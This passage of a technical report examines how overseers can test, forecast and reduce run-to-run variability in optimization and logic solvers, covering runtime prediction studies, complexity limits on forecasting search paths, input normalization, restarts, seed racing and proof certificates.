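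Even when the theorem applies, the bound can be too large to use. For the knapsack, n is 3 and Δ is 100. Reducing the capacity by one unit therefore gives a bound of 900, although no decision can change by more than 1. The bound is at least 2 for any constraint matrix that isn't all zeros, so it can never rule out a change in a yes-or-no decision. It can also grow very quickly with the size of the problem, since a 20-by-20 table containing only 1 and −1 can have a determinant of about ten trillion. Cook and colleagues note that similar results hold for mixed-integer programs, but these have the same limits. The theorem is most useful for problems with large quantities and simple constraints, such as the parcel problem.

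### Comparing the decisions

The theorem implies so little about most schedules that an overseer has to compare actual plans. The distance between two plans should reflect how much a change would burden the people affected.

| Use | A suitable distance |
| --- | --- |
| Crew or ship roster | Assignments added or removed, with more weight on those that start soon |
| Power-station schedule | Megawatt-hours moved between stations, plus extra starts and stops |
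| Electricity market | Payment redistribution, and the largest loss to any one participant |
| Warehouse network | Sites opened or closed, weighted by the cost of doing so |

The Coast Guard program used such weights. It counted swapping a patrol for another duty as 10, swapping maintenance for training as 1, and changes to the delayed cutter as 0. The tester also has to decide whether swapping identical items counts as a change, as it would if two identical generators had different owners.

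The test itself could go as follows.

1. Choose several real cases, including some busy days, and save the plan for each. Set the largest acceptable distance before looking at any results.
2. Solve equivalent variants with new seeds and different orders of variables and constraints. Translate each answer back to the original names before comparing it, or the shuffling itself will look like a change of plan.
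3. Make small real changes, one kind at a time, to costs, demand and capacities. Their size should match ordinary forecast errors or revisions, such as 0.1% and 1%.
4. Record the objective value, the final gap, the reason the run stopped and the distance from the original plan.
5. Check whether the original plan would still work with the changed data, and how much worse it would be than the new one.

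The last step separates necessary changes from avoidable ones. When A's value falls to 99, the old choice still fits and is only 1% worse than the new one, so an operator might reasonably keep it. When the capacity falls to 99, the old choice no longer fits, so it has to change.

The equivalent variants provide a baseline for judging the real changes. If reordering the file moves 40 assignments and a 0.1% rise in demand moves 42, the rise in demand probably explains very little of the movement. The tester can then repeat the runs with a smaller accepted gap. If the plans still differ when the gap is zero, there are probably several optimal plans, and the operator needs a rule for choosing between them.

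Random variants may miss a very different plan that the solver would also accept. The tester can search for one by reversing the Coast Guard method. The solver keeps the original constraints, holds the objective value within the accepted gap, and maximizes the distance from the saved plan. In the knapsack with A worth 101 and a 1% gap, this search finds the plan that takes B and C instead of A, so all three decisions change.

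If the greatest possible distance is small, any seed or reordering will produce a plan close to the original, provided the run reaches the accepted gap and ignoring numerical tolerances. This second search may be as hard as the first, but even if it doesn't finish, the solver's bound gives an upper limit on that distance. The limit applies only to the data tested, so the next day's demand figures would need a new search.

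## Forecasting behaviour on a new input

An overseer can predict how a deterministic system will behave on a new input by running it on that input beforehand, extrapolating from past runs, or deducing its behaviour from the code. Reproducibility helps much more with the first method than with the other two.

### Running the system beforehand

An operator who has the exact input in advance can predict nearly everything about the live run by rehearsing it. Bitwise reproducibility means the live run will match the rehearsal, provided the program, settings and machine stay the same and no wall-clock time limit cuts the run short.

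Running the system on the actual input in advance is useful when time passes between fixing the data and acting on the answer, although it isn't strictly prediction, because the system has already run on that input. An airline that closes its roster data on Monday and publishes the roster on Friday has four days to look for problems. A grid operator whose demand figures arrive 15 minutes before the schedule is due may have time for only one complete run. If that run finishes, the operator already has the schedule and gains little from repeating it.

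Operators can also run the system in advance on likely inputs, but a run at 12 megawatts doesn't generally show what will happen at 12.01. Predicting results between tested inputs takes an extra argument, which exists for some quantities. In the utility example, the cheapest plan costs 22 at a demand of 12 megawatts and also at 13. Any plan that meets a demand of 13 megawatts also meets every smaller demand, so the lowest cost can't fall as demand rises. It must therefore be 22 at every demand from 12 to 13. No similar argument applies to the running time or the search path.

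When a system has few possible inputs, a tester can try them all in advance, so that none is new when the system is in use. Determinism helps because each input needs only one run if runs repeat exactly. A controller that reads 20 on-off sensors has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and at a millisecond each the complete test takes about 17 minutes. But if the controller also uses the previous two readings from each sensor, its behaviour depends on 60 on-off values, and the same test would take about 37 million years. Exhaustive testing therefore suits small components, such as the rule that decides when to switch to a backup plan, but not a scheduling model with hundreds of numerical inputs.

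### Forecasting from past runs

The simplest forecast of run time uses no model. Suppose an operator has timed the solver on 99 past days and tomorrow's input comes from the same source, so that each of the 100 days is equally likely to have the longest run. Tomorrow's run then has a 1% chance of being the longest, even if run times are heavy-tailed. However, the forecast is the same whether tomorrow's input is easy or hard.

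*Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (Hutter, Xu and colleagues, 2012) uses machine learning to forecast how long a solver will take on an individual problem. Each problem is described by a list of features, 138 for SAT formulas and 121 for mixed integer programs. Some features are as simple as the number of variables. Others come from short trial runs, such as five seconds of CPLEX, so the forecast depends partly on running a solver first. The best method overall was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts problems by their features and forecasts the average time of similar past problems.

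Hutter and colleagues trained each model on part of a problem set and tested it on the rest. They measured errors in the base-10 logarithm of the running time, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The table gives some typical (root-mean-square) errors for random forests.

| Solver | Problems | Error in log₁₀ time | As a factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPLEX | One family of environmental planning problems | 0.02 | 1.05 |
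| MiniSat | Software verification | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| Gurobi | Another family of environmental planning problems | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| MiniSat | A mixture from SAT competitions | 0.47 | 3.0 |
| CPLEX | A large mixture of public MIPs | 0.64 | 4.4 |
| Gurobi | The same mixture of MIPs | 1.17 | 15 |

MiniSat's running times on the competition formulas varied by almost six orders of magnitude, so a forecast within a factor of three is informative. Less accurate forecasts than that helped SATzilla win five medals in each of the 2007 and 2009 SAT competitions. SATzilla uses the forecasts to choose a solver for each formula.

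An operator with a deadline needs more accurate forecasts. If the errors are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, an operator with a one-minute forecast for MiniSat would have to allow about 12 minutes to be 99% sure that the run finishes. The solver versions are also old, so an operator using a current version would need to measure the errors again.

An accurate forecast can take a long time to make. For MiniSat on industrial formulas, forecasts were typically off by a factor of 8.7 when they used only the numbers of variables and clauses, and by a factor of 3.3 when they used all the features. Computing all the features took 231 seconds on average and about 6,000 seconds in the slowest case, longer than the one-hour limit on MiniSat's own runs. A set of features that was faster to compute took 24 seconds on average and gave an error factor of 3.7.

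### Why these models forecast averages and spreads

Most features stay the same when someone reorders a problem or changes the seed. A model that uses only those features gives the same forecast for all 100 runs of neos-2624317-amur, although their running times differed enormously.

Suppose a problem takes 10 seconds with half of the seeds and 1,000 seconds with the other half. On a logarithmic scale, the best single forecast is 100 seconds, which is wrong by a factor of ten every time. More generally, if Y is the logarithm of the running time, then for any forecast based on the features,

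average of (Y − forecast)² ≥ average variance of Y among runs with the same features

More training data can't lower this limit. Giving the model the seed wouldn't help much either, because the seed's effect emerges only as the solver runs. Totals over many problems seem easier to forecast, since solver rankings stay fairly stable when SAT formulas are shuffled.

A forecast of the whole distribution at least shows how much the running time could vary. Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Neural Networks for Predicting Algorithm Runtime Distributions*, chose a family of curves that fitted past running times well. The best was usually the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the time follows a normal distribution. They then trained a small neural network to predict the parameters of a problem's curve from that problem's features. They tested five solvers and planners on seven datasets,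 with 100 seeds for each problem. On four datasets, the forecasts for unseen problems were nearly as good as curves fitted to those problems' own runs.

An operator could use such a forecast to estimate the risk of missing a deadline. For a lognormal distribution with median m and spread σ, the chance that a run takes longer than t is

P(T > t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/m)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a median of 60 seconds and σ = 1.5, the chance of exceeding 1,000 seconds is about 3%. If the true value of σ is 2, the chance is 8%, so a moderate error in the forecast spread more than doubles the risk.

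The method is worst at handling long runs, which matter most to this operator. Eggensperger and colleagues used only problems that the solver always finished within the time limit and left timeouts to future work. All four families of distributions they tried have a finite mean, so none can represent the heaviest tails that Gomes and colleagues found.

### A forecast of variability

Adegbindin and colleagues forecast the spread directly, as measured by their Weighted Variability Score. They used 820 MIPLIB problems, holding back a tenth for testing. On the test problems, the forecasts had a mean absolute error of 0.058 and a rank correlation of 0.65 with the true scores.

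The paper lists scores for 38 problems, and guessing their median of 0.20 for each would give an average error of 0.106. The model seems to do substantially better than this constant guess, but the comparison is rough because those 38 problems are not the test set. With only about 82 test problems, the true rank correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.77.

The most informative features fit the view that ties make a solver sensitive. The forecast tended to be higher when a large share of variables had a reduced cost of zero at the start of the search, a signal that can also trigger extra runs. Repeated coefficients in the objective also tended to raise the forecast, perhaps because they create more ties.

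Adegbindin and colleagues suggest applying the model as soon as the solver has finished its first relaxation. However, some of the features vary with the seed, and in the experiment they averaged those features over the same 100 runs whose spread the model had to forecast. An operator with a new problem would have values from only one run, which are noisier, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate a forecast from a single run would be.

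The study also left out problems on which the scores for SCIP and Gurobi differed by more than 0.15, and these may be harder to forecast than the rest. Even a perfect forecast of the score would not show how long the next run will take, because a low score can also mean that every run times out.

### Inputs of a new kind

Hutter, Eggensperger, Adegbindin and their colleagues all tested their models on problems held back from the collections used for training. These tests measure accuracy on new problems similar to the training problems. A grid operator's first severe heatwave, or the first day under new market rules, may produce a problem unlike any in the training data.

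For Gurobi, the typical forecast error rose from a factor of 2.4 on one family of problems to a factor of 15 on a mixed collection, even though the model had trained on other problems from that collection. Ridge regression, a simpler method, fits a formula to the features and can extend it far beyond the data. On the mixed MIPs, a few of its forecasts for CPLEX were so extreme that its typical error came to 270 million orders of magnitude.

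An operator would notice a forecast like that immediately. A random forest fails less visibly because it averages past run times. If no run in its training data took longer than an hour, it will never forecast more than an hour, however hard the new problem is.

Operators can better estimate future accuracy by splitting the data by date, for example by training on January to September and testing on October to December. They can also reject any forecast for an input whose features lie outside the range of the training data, though a problem may be new in a way that no feature measures.

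Forecasts about neural networks have similar limits. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) treats reproducibility and predictability as separate aims. Researchers can rely on some regularities, such as better performance with more computing power, but Nguyen notes that these typically hold only in closely related settings.

### Reasoning from the code

The overseer can read a complete description of a piece of software, which would seem to make software easier to predict than most things. Nguyen makes this point about neural networks, which mathematics and code specify completely, but says they are hard to make sense of. A deterministic solver is similar, since its code and input fix the result before the run starts. The overseer would like a shortcut, a method that finds the result faster than running the solver.

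No shortcut can forecast every program's answer. Suppose a forecasting program could always tell whether any program would answer "yes" to a particular input within a set number of steps, and needed far fewer steps itself. Someone could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program, forecasts what that program would answer when given its own text, and returns the opposite. Because forecasting takes so few steps, the contrary program finishes within the limit. When given its own text, it therefore returns the opposite of what was forecast within the allowed time, so the forecast is wrong.

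The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, implies that some yes-or-no problems can be solved in about n³ steps for inputs of size n, but not in about n². The theorem depends on no unproven assumption. However, it rules out only a shortcut for forecasting the behaviour of all programs, and a particular solver might still have one.

Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1988), in *How Easy Is Local Search?*, studied forecasts for a narrower class of programs, local searches such as hill climbing. They asked how hard it is to determine where a given search will stop, and built an example in which this is NP-hard:

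1. Take a logical formula with n variables, and read each way of setting them to true or false as a binary number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. Assume that 0, which makes every variable false, does not satisfy the formula.
2. Give a number a cost of zero if it satisfies the formula. Otherwise, let the cost be the number itself.
3. Start at 2ⁿ − 1, and let the only neighbour of each number be the one below it.

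The search counts down until it reaches a number that satisfies the formula, and stops at 0 if there is none. Forecasting whether it will stop at 0 therefore means deciding whether the formula has a solution. With 50 variables, the countdown could take about 10¹⁵ steps.

In this example, the stopping point that the program reaches is hard to find, but finding some stopping point is trivial because 0 has no neighbour and so always counts as one. Less artificial problems can have a similar gap in difficulty. According to *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022), other methods can solve some local search problems efficiently even though moving step by step would take exponentially long.

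### Which solution the simplex method finds

Later results use a class called PSPACE, which contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class. A fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class, including deciding whether a given logical formula has a solution. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

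For some problems, determining where a standard local search will stop is PSPACE-complete. Fearnley and Savani (2014), in *The Complexity of the Simplex Method*, credit this finding partly to Papadimitriou, Schäffer and Yannakakis's *On the Complexity of Local Search* (1990).

Fearnley and Savani studied the simplex method with Dantzig's rule, which at each step brings into the basis the variable with the most negative reduced cost. They proved that determining whether a given variable will be in the final basis is PSPACE-complete, regardless of how the method breaks ties. Other methods can solve any linear program efficiently, but predicting which optimal solution this version of the simplex method will find is extremely hard in the worst case.

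The proof builds a linear program that makes the simplex method carry out a long computation. The program contains two copies of a logical circuit and a clock. One copy computes a result and the other stores it as its next input. When the clock ticks, they swap roles. For a circuit with n input bits, this repeats 2ⁿ times, and the final basis reveals one bit of the last result. A quick way to forecast that basis would also be a quick way to forecast the outcome of the computation.

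If a linear program has only one optimal solution, the final solution is easy to forecast because any efficient method will find it. Fearnley and Savani also proved that determining whether the simplex method will ever bring a given variable into the basis is PSPACE-complete. Their proof doesn't rely on there being several optimal solutions, so the path can be hard to forecast even when the final solution is easy to forecast. Modern solvers mostly use other rules for choosing variables, so neither theorem applies to them directly.

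A long path can still be easy to forecast. Adler, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2014), in *On Simplex Pivoting Rules and Complexity Theory*, conjecture that nearly all known deterministic rules have paths that are hard to predict, but prove that the shadow vertex rule is an exception. This rule follows the solutions that are optimal as one objective gradually turns into another. The path visits a given corner exactly when some blend of the two objectives makes that corner optimal, which can be checked quickly even when the path is exponentially long.

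Some kinds of input also make local search easier to forecast. Suppose a search selects from n items that have only k different weights. The total weight depends only on how many items of each weight the search has selected, so there are at most (n + 1)ᵏ possible totals. A search that improves the total at every step must stop within that many steps, whichever improving steps it chooses. With 100 items and three weights, the limit is about a million steps.

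In *A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima*, Ganian, Hoang and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger limit on the number of steps for a broad class of problems, in which the power of n does not grow with k. The overseer can calculate such a limit for a new input before any run. The actual number of steps may be far below the limit but can't exceed it.

### Ordinary inputs and smoothed analysis

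The hardness results concern the worst inputs and don't show how often an operator will encounter one. A linear program that simulates a circuit has to be constructed carefully, and ordinary staffing problems are unlikely to resemble it. The results also don't rule out a forecasting method that is right 99 times in 100, or one that works only for a single company's models. Fearnley and Savani themselves point out that the simplex method performs well in practice.

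Smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced, helps to explain why. It starts with the worst possible input, adds a small random error to every number, and takes the average running time over those errors:

smoothed time = max over inputs x of E[T(x + σg)]

Here T is the running time, g is random noise, σ is the size of the noise, and E is the average over the noise. Spielman and Teng proved that this quantity grows only polynomially with problem size for the simplex method with the shadow vertex rule, even though the method's worst-case running time is exponential.

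Noise in the input can make a program's expected running time much shorter than its worst case. For example, a program might take one second unless its input lies within a millionth of 0.5, in which case it takes its worst-case time of 1,000 seconds. If measurement errors spread the input evenly over a range of 0.01 on either side of its true value, the chance of landing in the slow region is at most one in 10,000, so the smoothed time is about 1.1 seconds.

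This is a good reason not to expect exponentially long runs on linear programs built from measured data. The average also limits the risk of a long run, since at most 1% of runs can take more than 100 times the average. But the theorem is about running time, and the same small errors may still change the path and the answer.

Many models also contain numbers that have no measurement error. The rule that each flight needs exactly one captain has coefficients of exactly 1, and adding noise to them would change the rule. Spielman and Teng's result also covers linear programs, not the branch-and-bound search for whole-number answers. Gomes and colleagues found heavy-tailed running times on a school timetable, which shows that extreme running times can occur on realistic problems, so an operator of such a solver still needs to measure running times.

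### Outcomes that do not depend on the path

Instead of forecasting the search path, an overseer can often predict a property that holds on every path, such as meeting the demand constraint. Before the search begins, the relaxation gives a lower bound on the minimum cost, and any known plan gives an upper bound.

If a hill-climbing program accepts only improvements, its final answer can't be worse than its starting point. An operator can start from yesterday's plan, after checking that it still satisfies today's constraints, and know that the new plan will be at least as good by the program's own measure. This holds even on a day unlike any before, when a forecast from past runs might fail. The overseer needs either a proof that the code never returns an answer worse than its starting point or a final check that rejects any such answer.

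People can sometimes forecast an outcome confidently without a proof and without knowing the steps that will lead to it. A chess player facing a much stronger program can be almost certain of losing but can't reliably predict the program's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the program. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches and writes about AI risk, calls this "Vingean uncertainty", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. As a program becomes more capable, observers become less able to predict its individual actions and more confident of the final result.

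In chess, that confidence comes largely from past games. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. An advantage of 800 points gives an expected score of 0.99. Like other forecasts from past runs, this one depends on the next game being similar to the earlier ones.

Determinism can make a game-playing program's record of past results less reliable. If the program always gives the same reply in the same position, an opponent who beats it once can win again by repeating the same moves. 100 wins in identical games count as only one observation of the program's strength.

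A program's capability also helps an overseer predict only how well it will meet the goal it optimizes for. An overseer can expect a strong solver to find a cheap schedule without knowing which power stations it will choose. But if the model doesn't include noise for nearby residents, the solver's skill at cutting costs is no reason to expect a quiet schedule.

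## Reducing sensitivity and checking each answer

When nobody can forecast a solver's behaviour well enough, its operator can still make it less sensitive or check each answer before acting on it. Developers reduce sensitivity by changing the input, the search or the algorithm. A check doesn't depend on how the solver reached its answer.

### Rewriting equivalent inputs into one form

Normalization rewrites equivalent variants of an input into a single form before the solver starts. If every variant becomes the same file, a reproducible solver will behave the same way on all of them. Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues built a normalizer for SMT solvers after interviewing users, who ranked instability as their second-biggest concern (*Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization*, 2025). Many said they would welcome more stability even if it made the solver slower.

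Suppose one query contains "p < q" and "q + r = 10", and another contains "n + k = 10" and "m < n". They differ only in names and order, and the normalizer removes both differences:

1. Replace the names in each statement with placeholders, numbered in order of appearance. Both inequalities become "@1 < @2", and both sums become "@1 + @2 = 10".
2. Sort the statements by these patterns, which puts the inequality first in both queries.
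3. Rename the variables in the order in which they now appear. Both queries become "X1 < X2" and "X2 + X3 = 10".
4. Sort again, which settles some of the remaining ties.

When several statements have the same pattern, the normalizer compares where their variables occur in the rest of the query. If that doesn't distinguish the statements, the normalizer leaves them in their original order, so some variants still end up in different forms. A perfect normalizer exists, which considers every possible order and naming and picks the result that comes first alphabetically. But Amrollahi and colleagues show that perfect normalization is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. When they wrote, no known method was guaranteed to solve that problem quickly.

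They tested the approximate version on about 57,700 queries, with ten variants of each. In one category of arithmetic problems, the average number of distinct variants fell from 9.33 to 1.02. On the Dafny queries from Komodo, all ten variants stayed distinct, although the share of lines they had in common rose from 0.2% to 88%. Normalizing took less than 0.8% of the total time.

Amrollahi and colleagues measured stability by adding up the solving times for each category of queries, once for each of the ten variants, and comparing the ten totals. The totals became more alike in every category, for both Z3 and cvc5. But *Cazamariposas*, by Zhou, Shah and colleagues, describes the results on the Mariposa projects as mixed. Instability fell by 20% on one project, rose by 76% on another, and rose by 4% overall. The two findings are compatible because a total over thousands of queries can become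 steadier while more individual queries switch between success and failure. A developer whose program fails verification because of one query cares about the individual results.

Normalization also selects a variant regardless of how well the solver performs on it. If the standard form of a query happens to be slow to solve, every variant of that query becomes slow. On the DICE* queries, Z3's average score, which counts each failure as twice the time limit, was 19% worse after normalization.

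The method offers no guarantee when two inputs differ in substance. Adding one statement that sorts to the front can give every variable a new number, so a one-line edit may change the whole normalized file. Tomorrow's demand figures also define a different problem from today's, and rewriting the input cannot make the two problems the same.

### Pruning and repairing queries

Verification tools add thousands of background facts to each query, and most proofs need very few of them. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2024), in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, compared whole queries with the statements the solver used. In a typical query, the proof used between 0.06% and 3.76% of the statements, depending on the project. When they cut 545 unstable queries down to the statements used in their proofs, 78% became stable.

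Their tool, SHAKE, estimates which facts matter to a proof. It starts with the names in the goal, the statement the solver has to prove. Facts that mention one of those names are at distance 1, facts that share a name with those are at distance 2, and so on. SHAKE then drops every fact beyond a chosen distance. In Komodo, a typical query contained facts up to distance 8 but needed none beyond distance 2. Dropping facts can't create a false proof, since anything that follows from some of the facts also follows from all of them. However, it can remove a fact the proof needs.

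SHAKE made 29.7% of the unstable queries stable on Z3 and 41.3% on cvc5. These figures depend on knowing the best distance, which SHAKE took from an earlier successful proof of the same query. They apply to queries that have been proved before but might fail after a trivial edit. The study did not measure stability for queries with no earlier proof. The cvc5 figure excludes queries on which cvc5 originally timed out, so it isn't comparable with the Z3 figure. With the best distance known, Z3 solved 0.18% fewer queries than without SHAKE, and cvc5 solved 18% more.

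Cazamariposas repairs a query that is known to be unstable. It needs one variant of the query that succeeds and one that fails, and it compares how the solver used each statement about all values in the two runs. If the solver gave up quickly in the failing run, the tool looks for a statement that was applied too rarely and adds the missing cases. If the run timed out, the tool looks for a statement that was applied too often and either removes it or replaces it with the specific cases that the successful proof needed. It then runs the Mariposa test on the edited query.

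This repaired 431 of 615 unstable queries (70%), 375 of them with a single edit. In one case, the cause was a function from an unrelated library. To find it, the programmer would have had to consider six functions in the same file and everything in 27 imported libraries.

Searching for a repair can take a lot of processor time. Cazamariposas tests up to 20 edits with 180 variants each, for a maximum of 3,600 solver runs, which would take 60 hours if each reached the 60-second limit. The tool also edits the query rather than the program, so a developer still has to find a matching change in the source code.

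### Restarts

A restart stops a run that has taken too long and begins again with different choices. This works well against heavy tails, because a new run is likely to be short. In the earlier model of a heavy-tailed search, a run takes 2ⁱ steps with probability 0.4 × 0.6ⁱ, and the mean is infinite. Suppose the solver gives up after 4 steps and starts afresh. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784 and takes 2.32 steps on average, so the expected total is

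2.32/0.784 ≈ 3.0 steps

The chance that ten attempts in a row fail is less than one in four million. The cutoff doesn't need to be well chosen, since a cutoff of 512 steps would still give a mean of about 14.

Restarts do harm when every run is long, because a solver that restarts every ten minutes will never finish a problem that always needs an hour. Solvers therefore often raise the limit after each attempt. Each attempt must also differ from the last, since a deterministic solver that restarts from scratch with the same seed and settings will repeat its failure exactly. An operator can keep the procedure reproducible by fixing the list of seeds in advance and setting the cutoffs in units of work.

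Fischetti and colleagues describe a related method, usually called bet-and-run, that makes several short runs and continues only the one that looks most promising. Its success depends on how well the early part of a run predicts the rest.

They also propose running the start of the search several times with different seeds, collecting the cutting planes and good plans from every run, and passing them all to one final run. Using more early runs makes the start of the search more stable but slows the solver by taking processors away from other work. IBM included a version designed for speed in CPLEX 12.5.1. According to Adegbindin and colleagues, the results for the stability of the complete search were mixed.

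### Racing several seeds

A race starts several runs at once, each with its own seed, and stops when one of them finishes. This takes more processors, but it can use less processor time in total. Adegbindin and colleagues derive the condition for two runs. Let X₁ and X₂ be their independent running times, with mean μ. The shorter time is half the sum minus half the difference:

min(X₁, X₂) = (X₁ + X₂ − |X₁ − X₂|)/2

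The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, here measures inequality between running times:

G = (average of |X₁ − X₂|)/(2μ)

It is 0 if every run takes the same time and approaches 1 if a few runs account for nearly all the time. Taking averages in the formula for the shorter time gives

average time of the race = μ − μG = μ(1 − G)

Two processors work for that long, so the race uses 2μ(1 − G) of processor time. This is less than μ, the average for a single run, exactly when G is greater than 1/2.

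| Time of a single run | Mean of one run (seconds) | G | Mean of the race (seconds) | Processor time of the race (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 505 seconds | 505 | 0 | 505 | 1,010 |
| 10 or 1,000 seconds, equally likely | 505 | 0.49 | 257.5 | 515 |
| 10 seconds nine times in ten, otherwise 1,000 | 109 | 0.82 | 19.9 | 39.8 |

Racing wastes processor time on most benchmark problems. Using their recorded SCIP runs, Adegbindin and colleagues calculated that racing four seeds would raise the average processor time per problem from 2.44 to 9.35 hours. It would add only the roughly three percentage points of extra proofs reported earlier.

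They therefore tried to race only where it was likely to help. Their controller starts one ordinary run and, after the first relaxation, measures the share of variables outside the basis whose reduced cost is close to zero. A high share is a sign that the relaxation has several optimal bases, so if it is at least 25%, the controller launches three more runs. In the recorded data, the controller would have raced about half the time and caught 70% of the cases in which an extra seed helped. It would have produced a proof 46.2% of the time, compared with 45.7% for launching races at random equally often, so the signal is useful but weak.

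In the November 2026 trial on 130 problems, selective racing gave 77 proofs, while single runs and constant racing, which races four seeds every time, each gave 73. Constant racing should have done at least as well as selective racing, because it starts the same four seeds immediately instead of starting three of them late. Differences in running conditions probably explain why it didn't, since selective racing had launched no extra runs on three of the four problems where it beat constant racing.

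The trial gives stronger evidence that selective racing saves processor time than that it produces extra proofs. Selective racing used 43% less processor time than racing every time. However, the computing cluster reserved four processors for each job whether or not the controller used them, so reserved capacity fell by only about 6%.

A race can also make the answer harder to repeat. If two seeds lead to different optimal plans, which one the operator receives may depend on which processor was less busy. To avoid this, the operator can choose the run that needed the fewest units of work instead of the one that finished first by the clock. The other runs must then continue until they have used as many units as that run, which loses some of the time that the race saved.

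### Choosing the starting basis

Since an arbitrary choice among optimal bases can redirect a MIP search, a solver might do better by choosing deliberately. Adegbindin and colleagues call this LP-state steering in work published in October 2026. After the first relaxation, their program slightly changes the objective coefficients of variables whose reduced cost is close to zero and solves the relaxation again, which may lead to a different basis. It does this up to 20 times and ranks the results by ten features, such as how many variables still have fractional values. The parallel version then searches from the five highest-ranked bases at once and stops when one of them yields a proof.

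They tested this on 130 problems with about 50 seeds each and a two-hour limit. Standard SCIP solved the problem in 3,792 of 6,492 runs, and the parallel version did so in 3,894 of 6,498. On neos-2624317-amur, the problem from the start of this report, the number of successful runs rose from 46 to 49, and the largest search tree shrank from 2.2 million nodes to about 150,000.

The parallel version had six processors for each task, while standard SCIP had one. The experiment did not include a race between five ordinary searches with different seeds, so the gain may come mostly from running five searches. A version that picked one basis and used one processor solved 3,812 of 6,473 runs, and its search trees were no smaller on average. This suggests that choosing the basis contributed little by itself.

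The effect on variability was also limited. On the 68 problems that standard SCIP nearly always solved, the median problem's variability score fell by 9%. Over all 130 problems, the score improved on 73 and got worse on 57, a split that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17).

### Algorithms with a proven limit on change

All of these remedies adjust an existing solver, and their benefit has to be measured. Some researchers instead design algorithms for which they can prove that the output will rarely change much. Varma and Yoshida (2019), in *Average Sensitivity of Graph Algorithms*, study problems on graphs, which consist of points and the edges that connect them. For a deterministic algorithm, average sensitivity is the number of items in the answer that change when someone removes one edge, averaged over all the edges:

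average sensitivity = (1/m) × Σ |A(G) △ A(G − e)|

Here m is the number of edges, A(G) is the answer for the whole graph, and A(G − e) is the answer after edge e is removed. The symbol △ denotes the set of items in exactly one of the two answers. For a randomized algorithm, the definition compares the probability distributions of the two answers.

Suppose 1,001 workers stand in a row, and a program has to form as many pairs of neighbours as possible. It pairs workers 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, which makes 500 pairs and leaves out the last worker. If workers 1 and 2 can no longer work together, the only way to keep 500 pairs is to match 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on to the end of the row, which replaces every pair. On average, each of the 1,000 possible changes of this kind adds or removes a total of 250.5 pairs.

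A more stable program divides the row into groups of ten and forms pairs only within each group. It still makes 500 pairs at first. When one pair of neighbours can't work together, the changes stay within one group, and on average only 2.5 pairs appear or disappear. But the new answer may have 499 pairs when 500 are possible.

Varma and Yoshida's algorithms use the same principle. If a program can decide whether an item belongs in the answer by looking only at nearby parts of the graph, a distant change can't affect that decision. The algorithms have low average sensitivity on several problems, including matching and finding the set of connections with the lowest total weight. Many of them can return an answer slightly worse than the best. The guarantee is for average sensitivity, not the worst case. It applies only to these problems, and no similar guarantee exists for a general MIP solver.

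Replicable algorithms offer a related guarantee for programs that learn from samples of data. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, call an algorithm reproducible if it usually gives exactly the same output on two different samples from the same source, provided both runs use the same seed. They later adopted the word "replicable", which avoids confusion with repeating a run on identical data. In symbols, for samples S and S′ and shared random choices r,

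P(A(S; r) = A(S′; r)) ≥ 1 − ρ

where ρ is the accepted chance of a different output.

For example, a program that estimates an average might get 4.996 from one sample and 5.004 from another. It can use the shared seed to shift a grid of values 0.1 apart by a random amount, then round each estimate to the nearest value on the grid. The results differ only if a rounding boundary falls between the estimates, which has a probability of 0.008/0.1, or 8%. Rounding adds an error of up to 0.05. Cutting the chance of disagreement to 0.8% on the same grid would require estimates ten times closer together, which takes about 100 times as much data.

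The random shift is essential because the true average might lie on a boundary of a fixed grid, and two samples would then give different answers about half the time, no matter how large they were. Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023) prove in *Replicability and stability in learning* that, apart from trivial cases, every replicable algorithm must use randomness. Although a new seed is a source of variation in most of this report, a shared seed helps to remove variation here.

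For some tasks, no amount of data is enough for replicable learning. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) explains that the data needed depends on the Littlestone dimension, a measure of a task's complexity that can be infinite even when ordinary learning is easy. An example is learning a cut-off point on a continuous scale, such as the temperature above which a machine fails. An ordinary algorithm can learn the cut-off from a modest sample, but no algorithm can learn it replicably for every possible source of data.

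### Certificates for logic solvers

A certificate is a record that a solver produces with its answer so that a separate, simpler program can check the answer. The overseer doesn't have to predict the search or trust the solver, because a wrong answer should fail the check.

When a SAT solver finds values that satisfy a formula, anyone can check them by substituting them into the formula. A claim that no solution exists needs more evidence. A proof in the common DRAT format lists the clauses that the solver learned, in order, and ends with a contradiction. For each new clause, the checker assumes that the clause is false and works out the consequences. If they include a contradiction, the clause follows from the formula and the earlier clauses. DRAT also allows the solver to add certain clauses that don't follow logically but can't make a solvable formula unsolvable.

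With DRAT, the checker has to search for the earlier clauses that justify each step. The newer LRAT format names them, so the checker does no searching. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example small enough to check by hand, and it uses the same four clauses as the earlier example of backtracking:

1. x1 or x2
2. x1 or not x2
3. not x1 or x2
4. not x1 or not x2

The certificate adds two lines.

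| Line | Claim | Lines to use | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | x1 | 1, 2 | If x1 were false, line 1 would make x2 true, which contradicts line 2. |
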